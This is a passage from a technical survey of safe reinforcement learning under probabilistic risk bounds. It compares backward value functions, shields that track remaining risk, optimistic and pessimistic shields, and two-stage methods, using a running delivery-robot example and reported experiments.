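Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, replace the Lyapunov function with an estimate of past danger. Their *backward value function* B(s) is the average danger that the agent has accumulated by the time it reaches s. If V(s) is the expected danger from s onwards, they require

$$B(s)+V(s)-d(s)\le c$$

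in every state, subtracting the danger of s itself because both estimates include it. An agent can learn B from ordinary runs, and no linear programme is needed to set allowances. When updating a policy, the algorithm uses the old policy's B and assumes that the old policy takes over after the next action.

This condition gives little protection when an accident ends the run. The delivery robot has accumulated no danger in any state where it can still act, so B is 0 there. If we start from the always-slow policy, going fast has a threat of only 0.01 at each step, and the condition allows the robot to go fast at all ten steps, for a total risk of 9.6%.

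Satija and colleagues' safety theorem rules out this jump by also limiting the total variation distance between successive policies to (c − V₀(s₀))/(2·d_max·T²). By the identity for excess threats, a change this small can't use up the spare risk, whatever actions it favours. This limit is therefore enough to prove safety without the backward value function. However, it makes the robot's progress very slow. The first update can raise the probability of going fast by at most 0.00025, later updates have to be smaller still, and using half the spare risk would take roughly 1,400 updates.

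The backward value function is more informative when danger accumulates during a run. But it averages over runs, so an agent that has fallen into two pits gets the same limit as one that has reached the same place without falling into any. Giving them different limits requires tracking the danger accumulated in each run.

Satija and colleagues compared their method with the Lyapunov approach on a 12-by-12 grid, where the agent was allowed to pass through two pits on average. Their method respected the limit better but earned somewhat less reward. It also complied better on all the simulated robot tasks except one, where some training runs got stuck with unsafe policies. Their agents started from random policies and sometimes exceeded the limit early in training. The proof assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, which they acknowledge is not true of their implementation.

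### Recent work

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) still covers both of Chow and colleagues' methods. Researchers also still aim to keep every policy safe during learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires safety in every learning episode when the dynamics are unknown. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees with high probability that all policies selected during learning satisfy the limit on expected danger.

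*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a related construction that takes the danger budget as an input. A state is in the safe set for a given budget if some policy starting there can keep the expected discounted danger within that budget. Every such state has at least one safe action. A Lyapunov function fixes one allowance for each state, whereas here a state can be safe under one budget and unsafe under a smaller one.

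## Tracking how much risk remains

A Lyapunov function gives each state a fixed risk allowance, regardless of how the agent got there. If the delivery robot goes slowly for the first half of its trip, its later allowances don't rise, so it can't use the risk it left unused earlier. To do that, an agent has to keep track of how much risk it has already taken.

### What the agent has to remember

Suppose two robots are halfway through a ten-step trip, and one has gone fast at every step while the other has gone slow. Both are intact, and a fast step is equally dangerous for both. But only the robot that went slow may now go fast, because five fast steps already bring the risk to 4.9%. A rule that depends only on the current state would permit the same actions for both robots.

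Counting accidents doesn't help, because neither robot has had one. Some methods track the danger a run has accumulated and require every run to stay within the limit. A crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.05, so these methods never let the robot go fast. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small example in which the best safe policy takes a dangerous action half the time. Both an ordinary shield and a method that tracks accumulated danger rule out this policy. The robot instead needs to remember the chance of a crash it has accepted, even when no crash followed.

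Rules without memory can also fail to settle on a policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) describes an agent in a short corridor with a failure state at the left end and a goal at the right. In the cell next to the failure state, the agent can steer left or right, and it moves as intended with probability 0.7. From the cell to the right of that one, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves back. Every move costs 1, so steering left lowers the expected cost by ending the run sooner. The agent may take any action whose risk of failure is at most 0.85.

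If the agent's policy is to steer right, steering left just once has a risk of 0.82, so the rule permits it. But if the policy becomes to steer left every time, the risk is 0.89, and the agent has to switch back to steering right. The rule then permits steering left again, so the policy alternates forever. An agent with memory could steer left the first time and right afterwards, at a true risk of 0.82. Lee and colleagues want a policy that depends only on the current state, so they change the constraint.

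### Putting the remaining risk in the state

In their 2025 construction, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add one number to the state: a level q, which is the largest risk the agent may still run from there on. At the start, q equals the risk bound c. At each step, the agent chooses a probability π(a) for each action and a level q′(s′) for every state that might come next. It must choose these levels before chance decides which state that is. They have to satisfy

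$$\sum_a\pi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every }s',$$

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′. A designer computes β in advance with a method such as interval iteration. In unsafe states β is 1, so the level there has to be 1 as well.

The condition on β ensures that the robot always has a permitted action. If even the safest policy crashes in 20% of runs from an icy patch, a level of 0.1 there would leave the robot with none. When the level is at least β, the robot can always take the action with the least threat and assign the level β to each next state.

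For the delivery robot, β is 0 in every state except "crashed". A fast step leads to a crash with probability 0.01, so the condition is 0.01 + 0.99q′ ≤ q, and the next level q′ can be at most (q − 0.01)/0.99.

| Fast steps taken | Remaining level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 |
| 1 | 0.0404 |
| 2 | 0.0307 |
| 3 | 0.0209 |
| 4 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.0010 |

Each fast step lowers the level by slightly less than 0.01, because the remaining risk is divided only among the runs that haven't crashed. After five fast steps, the level is too low for the robot to take a sixth with probability 1, but it can take one with probability 0.104. This uses up the remaining risk and brings the robot's expected reward to 5, the most any safe policy can earn.

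A slow step leaves the level unchanged, so the robot can decide during the trip when to take its five fast steps. If traffic holds it up at step three, it can go fast at step eight instead. Goodall and Belardinelli's step allowances don't permit this, because the designer fixes the whole sequence before the run. Tracking the level also solves the problem where safe policy iteration got stuck. In that problem, a fast step earns 1 in the first half of the trip and 2 in the second, so the robot can save nearly all its risk for the second half and earn about 9.9 instead of 7.4.

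The method also handles risk that the agent can't avoid. In the earlier example, where the crossing carries a 4% risk, the level afterwards is (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or 0.0104. The agent can then take two of the 0.4% shortcuts, and a third with probability 0.61, whereas the constant threshold of 0.001 ruled out all nine.

### Dividing the level between possible next states

The agent can give some next states a higher level than others, as long as the average is within the limit. Suppose the robot has to cross the icy bridge on one trip in a thousand, at random, and a fast step there ends in a crash half the time. Giving the bridge a level of 0.5 uses only 0.0005 of the starting level. This leaves a level of 0.0495 for all other trips, which is still enough for five fast steps.

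At the fork with the 50% bound, the robot chooses a level for each road before it leaves the depot, and the two levels can add up to at most 1. Every saturated set at the fork corresponds to one such pair of levels, and the robot can learn which pair yields the most reward.

This is consistent with the theorem that no shield can allow exactly the safe policies, because the shields in that theorem observe only what the agent does on the road it takes. Here the agent also has to commit to a level for the road it doesn't take, which is the information those shields lack.

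### Why every policy is safe

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its actions and next levels from the current state and level has a risk of at most c in the original MDP. An agent following such a policy has to remember only one extra number, the current level.

The proof is an induction like the one for Lyapunov policies, with the level in place of the allowance. In every safe state, the probability of an accident within zero steps is 0, which is no higher than the level. If the probability within n steps is never above the level, the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the average next level, because an unsafe next state has a level of 1. That average is at most q. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for runs with no fixed horizon.

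A Lyapunov function fixes the allowances in advance, but here the agent chooses them during the run. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent makes its choices, so the bound also holds throughout training.

### When the best safe policy is included

If β is exactly the lowest achievable risk, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. The agent can imitate any safe policy by setting each level to the risk that policy would run from there on, because these levels satisfy both conditions.

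Hamel-De le Court and colleagues include policies that use the whole history in the comparison because their problem discounts reward but not risk, so a policy that depends only on the original state may fall short of the best. The enlarged MDP has a best policy whose action probabilities and chosen levels depend only on the current state and level. It may still randomise between actions, as the robot does at its sixth fast step.

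In practice, β is usually slightly too high. The best reward then approaches the true optimum as β becomes more accurate, if some policy has a risk strictly below c (Slater's condition). Without such a policy, a tiny error can make the problem unsolvable. For example, if the lowest achievable risk is exactly 0.05 and the computed bound is 0.0501, the starting level of 0.05 is too low.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss. Let δ be the largest error in β, and let B be a limit on the size of the total undiscounted reward. The best policy in the enlarged MDP then loses at most

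$$2B\,\frac{\delta}{\delta+c-\beta(s_0)}.$$

For the delivery robot, B is 10. If β is too high by 0.0001 everywhere outside the crash state, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee weakens as the bound approaches the lowest achievable risk, because the same error is then larger relative to the spare risk.

### Training an agent with a risk level

Learning algorithms are usually designed for a fixed set of actions, but the permitted action probabilities change with the level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the fact that the permitted probabilities form a simple shape whose corners each mix at most two actions. The agent therefore names two actions. If the first is permitted alone, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it mixes in just enough of the second to satisfy the condition. A robot that names "fast, then slow" goes fast as often as its chosen levels permit. If no mixture of the two is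 permitted, a fixed rule picks a permitted mixture near them.

They tested the method on six environments:

| Environment | States | Steps per run | Risk bound | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
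| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 600 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pacman | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

In the streaming task, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty and should use the fast setting at most 20 times. In the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, the agent moves on a grid, sometimes in an unintended direction, and has to avoid bombs or lava. In Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The coins don't affect safety, so β is computed without them, which makes the number of states far smaller.

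They trained the shielded agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that maximises reward, and compared it with unshielded PPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization. The shielded agent stayed within the bound throughout training in every environment. On the bomb and bridge tasks, it also reached the maximum reward of 1 or came close. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most environments and much more slowly on the bridges, where the quickest route to the goal is too risky and the agent has to find a longer one.

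The Lagrangian method and Constrained Policy Optimization appeared to learn the constraint but did not maximise the reward in any environment. The very low bounds might have caused this, so some tests were repeated with a bound of 0.5. Constrained Policy Optimization then found the best policy on the streaming task and the simpler bomb task, staying roughly within the limit, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian method did not converge on either task, and neither method converged within a million steps on the harder tasks.

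These comparisons give the shield an advantage, because it starts with the exact probabilities that matter for safety while the other methods have to learn about danger from experience. So the experiments are stronger evidence that an agent can learn well with a risk level in its state than that the shield is a better learning method.

### What the extra number costs

Adding the level to the state gives even a small MDP infinitely many states, because the level can be any number between β and 1. The agent also has more to choose, since an action that can lead to 50 different states requires 50 levels. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that this can slow learning.

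The larger drawback is that the designer has to know the transition probabilities relevant to safety. If β is too low or the probabilities are wrong, the levels no longer limit the true risk. *Robust Shielding* requires only a range for each probability and checks the condition against the worst case.

ProSh replaces the known probabilities with a learned estimate of the lowest expected danger of each action. It guarantees that expected accumulated danger exceeds the limit by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for danger and Δ is the largest error in the estimate. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.001, the excess can be up to 0.2, four times the robot's risk bound. The guarantee is useful only if the estimate is very accurate or the limit is large.

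ProSh also leaves the agent less to choose. The agent picks one level for each action, and a fixed rule gives every possible next state the same spare risk. This can lose reward when an action's outcome is random. At the fork, both roads must get a level of 0.5. If being reckless earns 2 on the left road and 1 on the right, the robot can earn at most 0.75 on average, while giving all the risk to the left road would earn 1. The optimality result for ProSh therefore covers only environments in which each action has a single possible outcome.

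The method was tested on six simulated robot tasks with limits of 5 or 10 units of expected danger. It stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. The two navigation tasks were harder. There, its average danger was close to or below the limit, but it earned less reward than Constrained Policy Optimization, which broke the limit.

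### Checking one history at a time

A planner can examine the history itself instead of storing a risk level. Under a bound on a policy's probability of failure, accepting more risk on one branch leaves less for the others. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) avoids this dependence by imposing a condition on each history separately. If every history a policy can produce meets the condition, the policy satisfies the bound. A planner can therefore discard a history that fails the condition without knowing what the policy does elsewhere.

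The condition is stricter than necessary, so it may exclude the best safe policy. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the method lost a few percent of the reward on average. In return, it took only three minutes to find a policy for a problem with about 35 trillion states. Ayton and Williams also let the risk bound rise with expected reward, since the owner of a probe exploring a distant ocean might accept more danger for better samples. Their method returns only deterministic policies, which are easier to interpret and repeat.

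### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Heck and colleagues want a shield that works with any agent, including one that doesn't choose risk levels. When their shield rejects a choice d, a set of action probabilities, it restricts the agent to actions that don't raise the lowest achievable risk.

Let V^min(s) and V^max(s) be the lowest and highest risks that any policy can have from s. Let Θ^min(s, d) and Θ^max(s, d) be the average threats of the choice d when the policy that takes over afterwards has the lowest or highest risk. If Pr(h_k) is the probability of the first k steps of the run, given the agent's choices, then

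$$\text{incurred risk}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[\Theta^{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V^{\min}(s_k)\big],$$

$$\text{incurred safety}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big[V^{\max}(s_k)-\Theta^{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big].$$

*Incurred risk* measures how much danger the observed choices have added compared with the safest policy, and *incurred safety* measures how much they have removed compared with the riskiest one. Both include the newly proposed choice.

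The *optimistic shield* accepts a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most c − V^min(s₀). It assumes the agent would have been as careful as possible on every branch that did not occur. It never interferes with a safe policy, because the incurred risk along one run can't exceed the policy's total excess risk. If the delivery robot tries to go fast at every step, its incurred risk is 0.049 after five steps and would be 0.0585 after six, so the shield blocks the sixth fast move.

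A robot can bypass this shield by randomizing. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between fast and slow at the first step, then goes fast at the other nine regardless of the result. Each result has a probability of one half, so the shield gives the later steps half their usual weight. The incurred risk reaches only 0.048 in either case, and the shield never intervenes, although the policy's true risk is 9.1%. Heck and colleagues call the shield's guarantee weak safety, meaning that the choices on each observed run are consistent with some safe policy, but the agent's actual policy may be unsafe.

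The *pessimistic shield* makes the opposite assumption, that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risk on every other branch. It accepts a choice only if the incurred safety is at least V^max(s₀) − c, so every policy it allows is safe. The delivery robot's highest possible risk is 0.0956, so it needs an incurred safety of at least 0.0456. Each slow step adds about 0.009, so the robot can choose freely only after five slow steps.

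The robot gets this much freedom only because its trip has no branches other than a crash. At the fork, the pessimistic shield blocks recklessness on both roads because, for each road, it assumes that the robot would be reckless on the other. In an environment with many chance events, each run is improbable, so careful behaviour during it adds very little incurred safety. On the benchmarks that Heck and colleagues used, the pessimistic shield permitted hardly anything beyond the most careful actions.

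### Building a shield from recorded runs

A third approach records what the shield has already permitted on other branches instead of making assumptions about them. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the most careful actions. They then go through a log of past runs, in which each entry is a history and the choice the agent proposed next. They consider the entries one at a time and add each to the shield only if the resulting shield is still safe.

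To check this, they work backwards through the recorded histories to find the highest risk of any policy the shield would permit. At each history, they take the risk of the most dangerous permitted choice. Where chance decides what happens next, they average the risk over the possible outcomes. They keep the new entry if the resulting risk at the start state is at most c.

If the log contains a trip where the delivery robot tried to go fast at all ten steps, the shield accepts the first five fast choices and rejects the rest. It can also accept the fast choices from a trip with five slow steps followed by five fast ones. The two trips differ because of the agent's choices rather than chance, so the check counts only the more dangerous one. With enough log entries, the shield lets the robot go fast at any five steps. It also catches the coin-tossing robot, because the check adds up the danger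 from both results of the toss.

The order of the log affects which entries are accepted. At the fork, whichever reckless choice appears first uses up the whole bound and excludes the other. Early entries of little use can therefore exclude better ones later, so Heck and colleagues suggest first filtering the log with another shield. Each decision to accept or reject an entry agrees with some saturated shield, so the process never rejects an entry it could still have added safely.

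The method also works without an existing log. The *online* version starts with only the most careful actions and adds the agent's proposals after each run. It blocks a new choice, even a harmless one, the first time the agent proposes it, and may permit it from the next run on. In tests on models with up to 87,000 states, the online shield handled at least 700 proposals per second, and none of the shields built from records needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

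### Why the shield must not change during a run

A new choice should not be added immediately, even though the safety check takes little time. If it were, the shield would permit recklessness at the fork on whichever road the robot took, just as if the designer had waited until then to divide the risk.

Every check is correct, but none includes both reckless choices, because each run records only the road the robot took. If the shield changes only between runs, the choice recorded on the left road is already there when the robot later goes right. The check then gives a risk of 1, and the shield rejects the reckless choice on the right.

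### Forgetting part of the history

A shield that distinguishes every history learns slowly, because accepting a choice after one history gives it no information about the same state reached another way. Heck and colleagues therefore also build *memoryless* shields, which record only the state and the permitted choice. Each entry applies however the agent reached the state, and the shield takes less space to store. But each safety check has to cover the whole MDP, which can take longer.

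For the delivery robot, whose state includes the step number, a memoryless shield resembles a list of permitted actions for each step. If it accepts going fast with probability 1 at the first five steps, it must reject doing so at the other five, even for a robot that has gone slow at every step so far. Unlike a list, the shield can restrict probabilities, so it can also accept going fast with probability 0.1 at one more step. Heck and colleagues define a compromise, a shield that uses only the last few steps of the history, but leave it for future work.

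## Searching the set for reward

Once a designer has listed the secure actions for each state and step, finding the best policy in the set is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent only has to choose from the listed actions, and the learning method needs no information about risk. An agent that tracks its remaining risk, by contrast, has to choose both action probabilities and future risk levels.

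### The reconnaissance and planning MDPs

Maeda and colleagues turn the constrained problem into two MDPs with the same states and transition probabilities. The *reconnaissance MDP* has danger instead of reward, so solving it means finding the policy with the lowest risk. The *planning MDP* has the original reward, but the agent may take only secure actions, or the fallback action where no action is secure. The procedure has three steps:

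1. Solve the reconnaissance MDP, or choose a baseline policy by hand.
2. Compute the threat of each action under this baseline and list the actions within the threshold.
3. Look for the policy with the highest reward in the planning MDP, using any standard method.

Only the first two steps involve danger. An imperfect solution to the reconnaissance MDP still gives a safe set, as long as the baseline's risk from the start state is within the threshold. An imperfect solution to the planning MDP reduces reward but does not affect safety.

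For the delivery robot, the reconnaissance MDP gives a baseline policy of always going slow. With the earlier thresholds of 0.01 for the first five steps and 0 for the last five, the planning MDP allows two actions in the first half and one in the second. Working backwards, a fast step is worth 1 at step five, 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99 at step four, and 4.90 at step one. The best policy goes fast whenever the list permits it.

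### Learning with a shorter list of actions

When the environment is too large for this backward calculation, an agent can learn from experience instead. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{t+1}(s')}Q(s',a'),$$

where s′ is the next state and A_{t+1}(s′) is the list of secure actions there. Deep Q-learning, or DQN, uses a neural network for Q. Maeda and colleagues chose this method for the planning MDP.

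The maximum must cover only the listed actions. Suppose a fast step earns 200 at step ten and 1 at every other step, but the robot's list doesn't allow it to go fast at step ten. If the maximum covered all actions, the robot would learn that arriving intact at step ten is worth 200, and that a 1% chance of losing this outweighs the reward of 1 for an earlier fast step. It would go slow for the first five steps to protect a reward it can't collect, and earn nothing instead of 4.9.

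DQN explores by taking random actions, and these must also come from the list for the risk bound to hold during training.

### Removing states without secure actions

In a state with no secure action, the agent has to take its fallback action, so there is nothing for it to learn. Maeda and colleagues found it cumbersome to compute Q in such states and removed them from the planning MDP. If an action leads to an insecure state, they treat everything that happens until the agent is back in a secure state as part of that action's outcome. The new transition probability from one secure state s₁ to another, s₂, is

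$$P'(s_2\mid s_1,a)=P(s_2\mid s_1,a)+\Pr(\text{detour from }s_1\text{ to }s_2\text{ after }a).$$

A detour starts when action a takes the agent into an insecure state. The agent then takes the fallback action in each insecure state until it reaches a secure state, where the detour ends.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a junction and the threshold is 0.005. Going slow takes it to the main street with probability 0.9 and onto an icy slope with probability 0.1. Crossing the slope to the main street takes two steps, each with a 1% chance of a crash even if the robot goes slow, so neither step has a secure action. In the reduced MDP, going slow at the junction leads to the main street with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.998 and to a crash with probability 0.002. Going slow is secure there because the robot seldom slides onto the slope. The reduced MDP leaves out the slope, so the learner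 doesn't have to estimate anything for it.

A simulator can take the fallback action until the agent reaches a secure state, has an accident or runs out of time, and then give the learner the whole sequence as a single transition, so these probabilities don't have to be calculated.

Maeda and colleagues leave the rewards earned during a detour out of their definition of the reduced MDP, although they call the reduced MDP equivalent to the original for the policies in the set. The reward for an action should include the average reward of the detour it may lead to. If rewards are discounted, a detour of k steps should also multiply all later rewards by γᵏ. The robot on the slope earns nothing for slow steps and its rewards aren't discounted, so only the two lost steps matter, and it can account for those by keeping the step number in its state. For a simulated car that loses 200 points in a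 crash, the definition would leave out the penalty for any crash during a detour. This omission doesn't make the listed actions any more dangerous, but it may lead the learner to choose the wrong one.

### The navigation tasks

Maeda and colleagues tested the procedure on three simulated tasks in 2019:

- In *Circuit*, a car has to complete a lap without hitting the wall. It earns about 1,250 points per lap and loses 200 for each collision. An episode lasts 200 steps, roughly the time needed for one lap.
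- In *Jam*, an agent has to leave a room without touching eight randomly moving obstacles. It can earn about 85 points by reaching the exit and loses 50 for each collision. An episode lasts 100 steps.
- In *Point Gather*, an agent collects two apples, worth 10 points each, while avoiding ten bombs.

In Circuit and Jam, the agent chooses among 15 combinations of steering and acceleration. In Jam, obstacles disappear when they enter one of three corner zones, because otherwise the agent would sometimes have no way to avoid a collision.

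The baseline for Circuit and Jam was the random driver described earlier, which mostly stays on course and sometimes turns or changes speed. One neural network estimated the threat from a single fixed point, and another estimated the threat from a single moving obstacle. The first had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, the second had three hidden layers of 500 units, and both had 15 outputs, one for each action. Adding up the threats from the points of a wall, or from the obstacles in a crowd, gave an upper bound on their combined threat.

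The training data came from a billion simulated paths, 10,000 from each starting state. If Maeda and colleagues divided each state's paths evenly among the 15 actions, the estimate for each action in that state came from only about 670 paths, though a network can combine information from similar states.

For the planning MDP, they trained a DQN with one convolutional layer and three fully connected layers. They compared the complete procedure with three other methods:

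- *Model predictive control* (MPC) simulates a few steps ahead before every move and takes the action with the highest reward among those that look safe.
- DQN with a risk penalty ran with three different penalty weights on each task.
- Constrained Policy Optimization ran from a public implementation, with a small network of two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

### Results where the agents trained

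Over ten training runs, the two-stage method had the lowest crash rate in Circuit and Jam and the highest reward at almost every stage of training. In Point Gather, a penalised DQN earned more reward but crashed in about 80% of episodes.

The following table gives each trained agent's average reward in Circuit, with its crash rate in brackets. The learning agents trained on the circuit in the first row.

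| Circuit | Two-stage method | Four-step MPC | DQN, no added penalty | DQN, penalty weight 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1439 (0%) | 1055 (35%) | 1432 (5%) | 933 (40%) |
| Narrowed | 377 (0%) | 959 (55%) | −151 (100%) | −145 (99%) |
| Circular | 130 (0%) | 351 (0%) | −189 (100%) | −171 (100%) |
| Seconds per episode | 1.0 | 36.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the original circuit, the two-stage method earned only 7 points more than DQN with no added penalty. The DQN agent lost about 10 points per episode to collisions, so without those losses the two would have earned almost the same. Restricting the agent to listed actions therefore barely reduced its reward on this circuit and eliminated the observed crashes.

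MPC crashed on more than a third of its runs, even though it considered only actions that were safe in its simulations. A car moving at speed may need more than four steps to stop or turn, so it can enter a state where a crash is unavoidable before the search detects any danger. The threat networks used simulations that were hardly longer, at five steps, but these counted collisions by a driver who steers at random, so the networks gave a warning when a careful driver could still avoid the wall.

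The corresponding results for Jam, where the agents trained with eight obstacles, were:

| Number of obstacles | Two-stage method | Two-step MPC | Three-step MPC | DQN, penalty weight 5 | DQN, penalty weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2 (0%) | 47.5 (33%) | 77.5 (5%) | 77.2 (4%) | 4.4 (17%) |
| 8 | 69.1 (0%) | 21.3 (59%) | 65.3 (20%) | 47.1 (38%) | −1.0 (24%) |
| 15 | 33.0 (2%) | −2.5 (80%) | 36.6 (45%) | 16.5 (66%) | −16.8 (51%) |
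| Seconds per episode | 1.2 | 2.8 | 285 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With eight obstacles, the two-stage method had the highest reward and no observed crashes. Three-step MPC earned nearly as much reward but crashed in a fifth of its episodes and took almost three seconds to choose each move. Maeda and colleagues couldn't run a longer search in a reasonable time.

These times are for running the agents on 2019 hardware and don't include simulating the billion paths or training the networks. MPC needs no training, so it could still take less computation overall for someone who wants only a few episodes. The time per move matters much more for a robot that has to react many times a second.

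### Moving the agents to changed environments

Because the designer adds up threats from single points and obstacles, the same networks also give a list of secure actions for a new layout. The agent then chooses from this list using the Q-values it learned in the old environment.

In these tests, the crash rate stayed low but the reward often dropped sharply. On the narrowed circuit, the two-stage agent earned 377 points, which is less than half a lap, while MPC earned 959 but crashed in 55% of its episodes. On the circular track, neither method crashed, and MPC earned 2.7 times as much as the agent. The reward probably dropped partly because the agent's Q-values still described the old circuit, so they didn't reliably show which secure action would make progress. A narrower track also has more places where the summed threat from the wall exceeds the threshold.

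With 15 obstacles in Jam, the two-stage agent crashed in 2% of its episodes and earned slightly less reward than three-step MPC, which crashed in 45%. The small difference in reward understates MPC's progress because its score includes collision penalties. Without them, MPC would have earned at least 59 points, compared with about 34 for the two-stage agent. A designer who cares mainly about reaching the exit might prefer MPC, but one with a strict limit on collisions would not.

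DQN's failure on the new circuits is weaker evidence for the two-stage method. Maeda and colleagues explain that the DQN agent had no information about the new wall's position. The two-stage agent got this information from its threat function, and MPC got it from its simulator. A fairer comparison would have given DQN the wall's position and trained it on many different circuits.

### Why the low crash rates are not guaranteed

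Maeda and colleagues didn't show that the random driver met the corollary's condition on the baseline's own risk. For a 5% bound and 200 steps, the condition requires that risk to be at most 0.00025.

The threats also covered only five steps of episodes that lasted 100 or 200 steps. Each network could underestimate the threat in states unlike those in its training data. The preprint gives neither the threshold used in the experiments nor a risk bound, so the observed crash rates can't be compared with a guaranteed level of safety.

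The agents may have been safe partly because other errors made the estimated threats too high. The random driver doesn't react to obstacles, and points on a wall are counted multiple times. Both errors make an agent more cautious, while the short simulations make it less so. Nobody measured the combined effect of these errors, which could differ in another environment. In practice, the summed threat served as a warning that a collision was near, and it took into account the agent's speed and direction.

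A crash rate of 0 in a test also doesn't show that the risk is 0. The preprint doesn't give the number of test episodes. If there were 100, an agent with a true risk of 3% would have about a 5% chance of finishing them all without a crash. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary test runs can miss failures entirely, even when testing uses as much computation as training.

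### The 2021 version and later two-stage methods

The 2021 conference version keeps the two MDPs but emphasizes the simulation of rare dangerous events more. Maeda and colleagues also present an approximate version of the procedure that makes the reconnaissance MDP much easier to solve. The abstract omits the 2019 abstract's claim that the method makes no compromise on the safety constraints.

*A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space* (Westley and Rens, 2025) also finds a set of policies first and then runs an ordinary learner inside it. The paper compares two ways of finding the set. The first uses known transition probabilities to calculate the chance that an action violates a constraint at the next step. The second learns a value that also includes later violations, assuming that the agent always takes the safest action afterwards. This value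 is close to a threat function with the least dangerous policy as its baseline.

The learned version consistently did better than the calculated one in a simulated taxi task, especially with more constraints. This fits the difference in how far ahead they look, since an action can be harmless at the next step but make a later accident unavoidable. Both versions violated constraints less often than standard Q-learning, though they sometimes earned less reward. Neither keeps the total risk of a run within a chosen bound. If the delivery robot's owner accepted a 5% chance of a crash at each step, the calculated version would let the robot go fast at all ten steps.

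An agent trained by Maeda and colleagues' method still needs its list of secure actions after training, because it has never learned to avoid the others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* also trains an ordinary learner that doesn't handle the constraint itself, while a separate rule intervenes when the learner's actions look too dangerous. But the trained policy has a safety guarantee even when the rule is switched off, which is useful if the final machine can't run the threat function fast enough.

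The fallback action can also reduce reward, because the designer chooses it only for its low threat. Suppose two actions on the icy slope have threats of 0.0100 and 0.0101, and the second gets the robot to its destination much sooner. Under the narrower set, the robot must still take the first. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise shields with a fixed fallback controller for ignoring how different safe actions affect later performance. Their shield simulates safe continuations and uses them to update the agent's Q-values near its current state. In grid environments with a known model, this improved performance while keeping a hard safety guarantee.

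## Building the set when the dynamics are unknown

Every construction so far relied on known transition probabilities or a simulator that reproduces them. An agent with neither has to estimate threats from its own experience. If it applies a threshold to those estimates, it may admit an action whose true threat is too high.

### What a confidence level adds

Suppose a fast step ends in a crash 1% of the time, but the delivery robot's owner doesn't know this rate. The robot has about a 60% chance of taking 50 fast steps without crashing. If it does, the estimated threat is 0, so going fast is allowed under any threshold. The robot may then go fast at all ten steps, with a true crash risk of 9.6%.

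A more careful owner uses an upper confidence limit, a number calculated from the data that is at least as high as the true rate in, say, 95% of possible data sets. After 50 fast steps without a crash, this limit is still 5.8%, so a 5% bound rules out any policy that is certain to take at least one fast step.

The guarantee is now that, with confidence 1 − δ, every policy in the set has a risk of at most c. Otherwise, the data are misleading and the set may contain a policy that crashes on every trip. Averaged over all possible data, the probability of an accident on a trip is at most (1 − δ)c + δ, which is just under 5% when c = 0.04 and δ = 0.01. But an owner with misleading data could face a much higher risk on every trip until new data correct the estimates.

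A learning method needs either some knowledge at the start or a period that its guarantee doesn't cover. If the robot assumes that every untried action is too dangerous, it never goes fast and so never learns how dangerous speed is. Assuming instead that untried actions are harmless leaves it unprotected on its first trips.

### Learning a backup policy and a shield together

Goodall and Belardinelli train a task policy to maximise reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of an accident. The shield accepts the task policy's action only if its threat under the backup is below that step's allowance ε_t. As the backup gets safer, threats fall and the shield accepts more of the task policy's actions.

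Their method, RECREG, has three modes:

- With a *known model*, it computes the safest backup and the exact threats before learning starts. Only the reward is unknown.
- With a *learned model*, it counts observed transitions, estimates their probabilities and uses them to calculate the threat of each proposed action over the next H steps.
- With *no model*, it keeps a table of estimated threats and updates it after every step. If the agent enters an unsafe state, the estimate moves towards 1. Otherwise it moves towards the estimated threat of the backup's action in the next state, with one step fewer to go.

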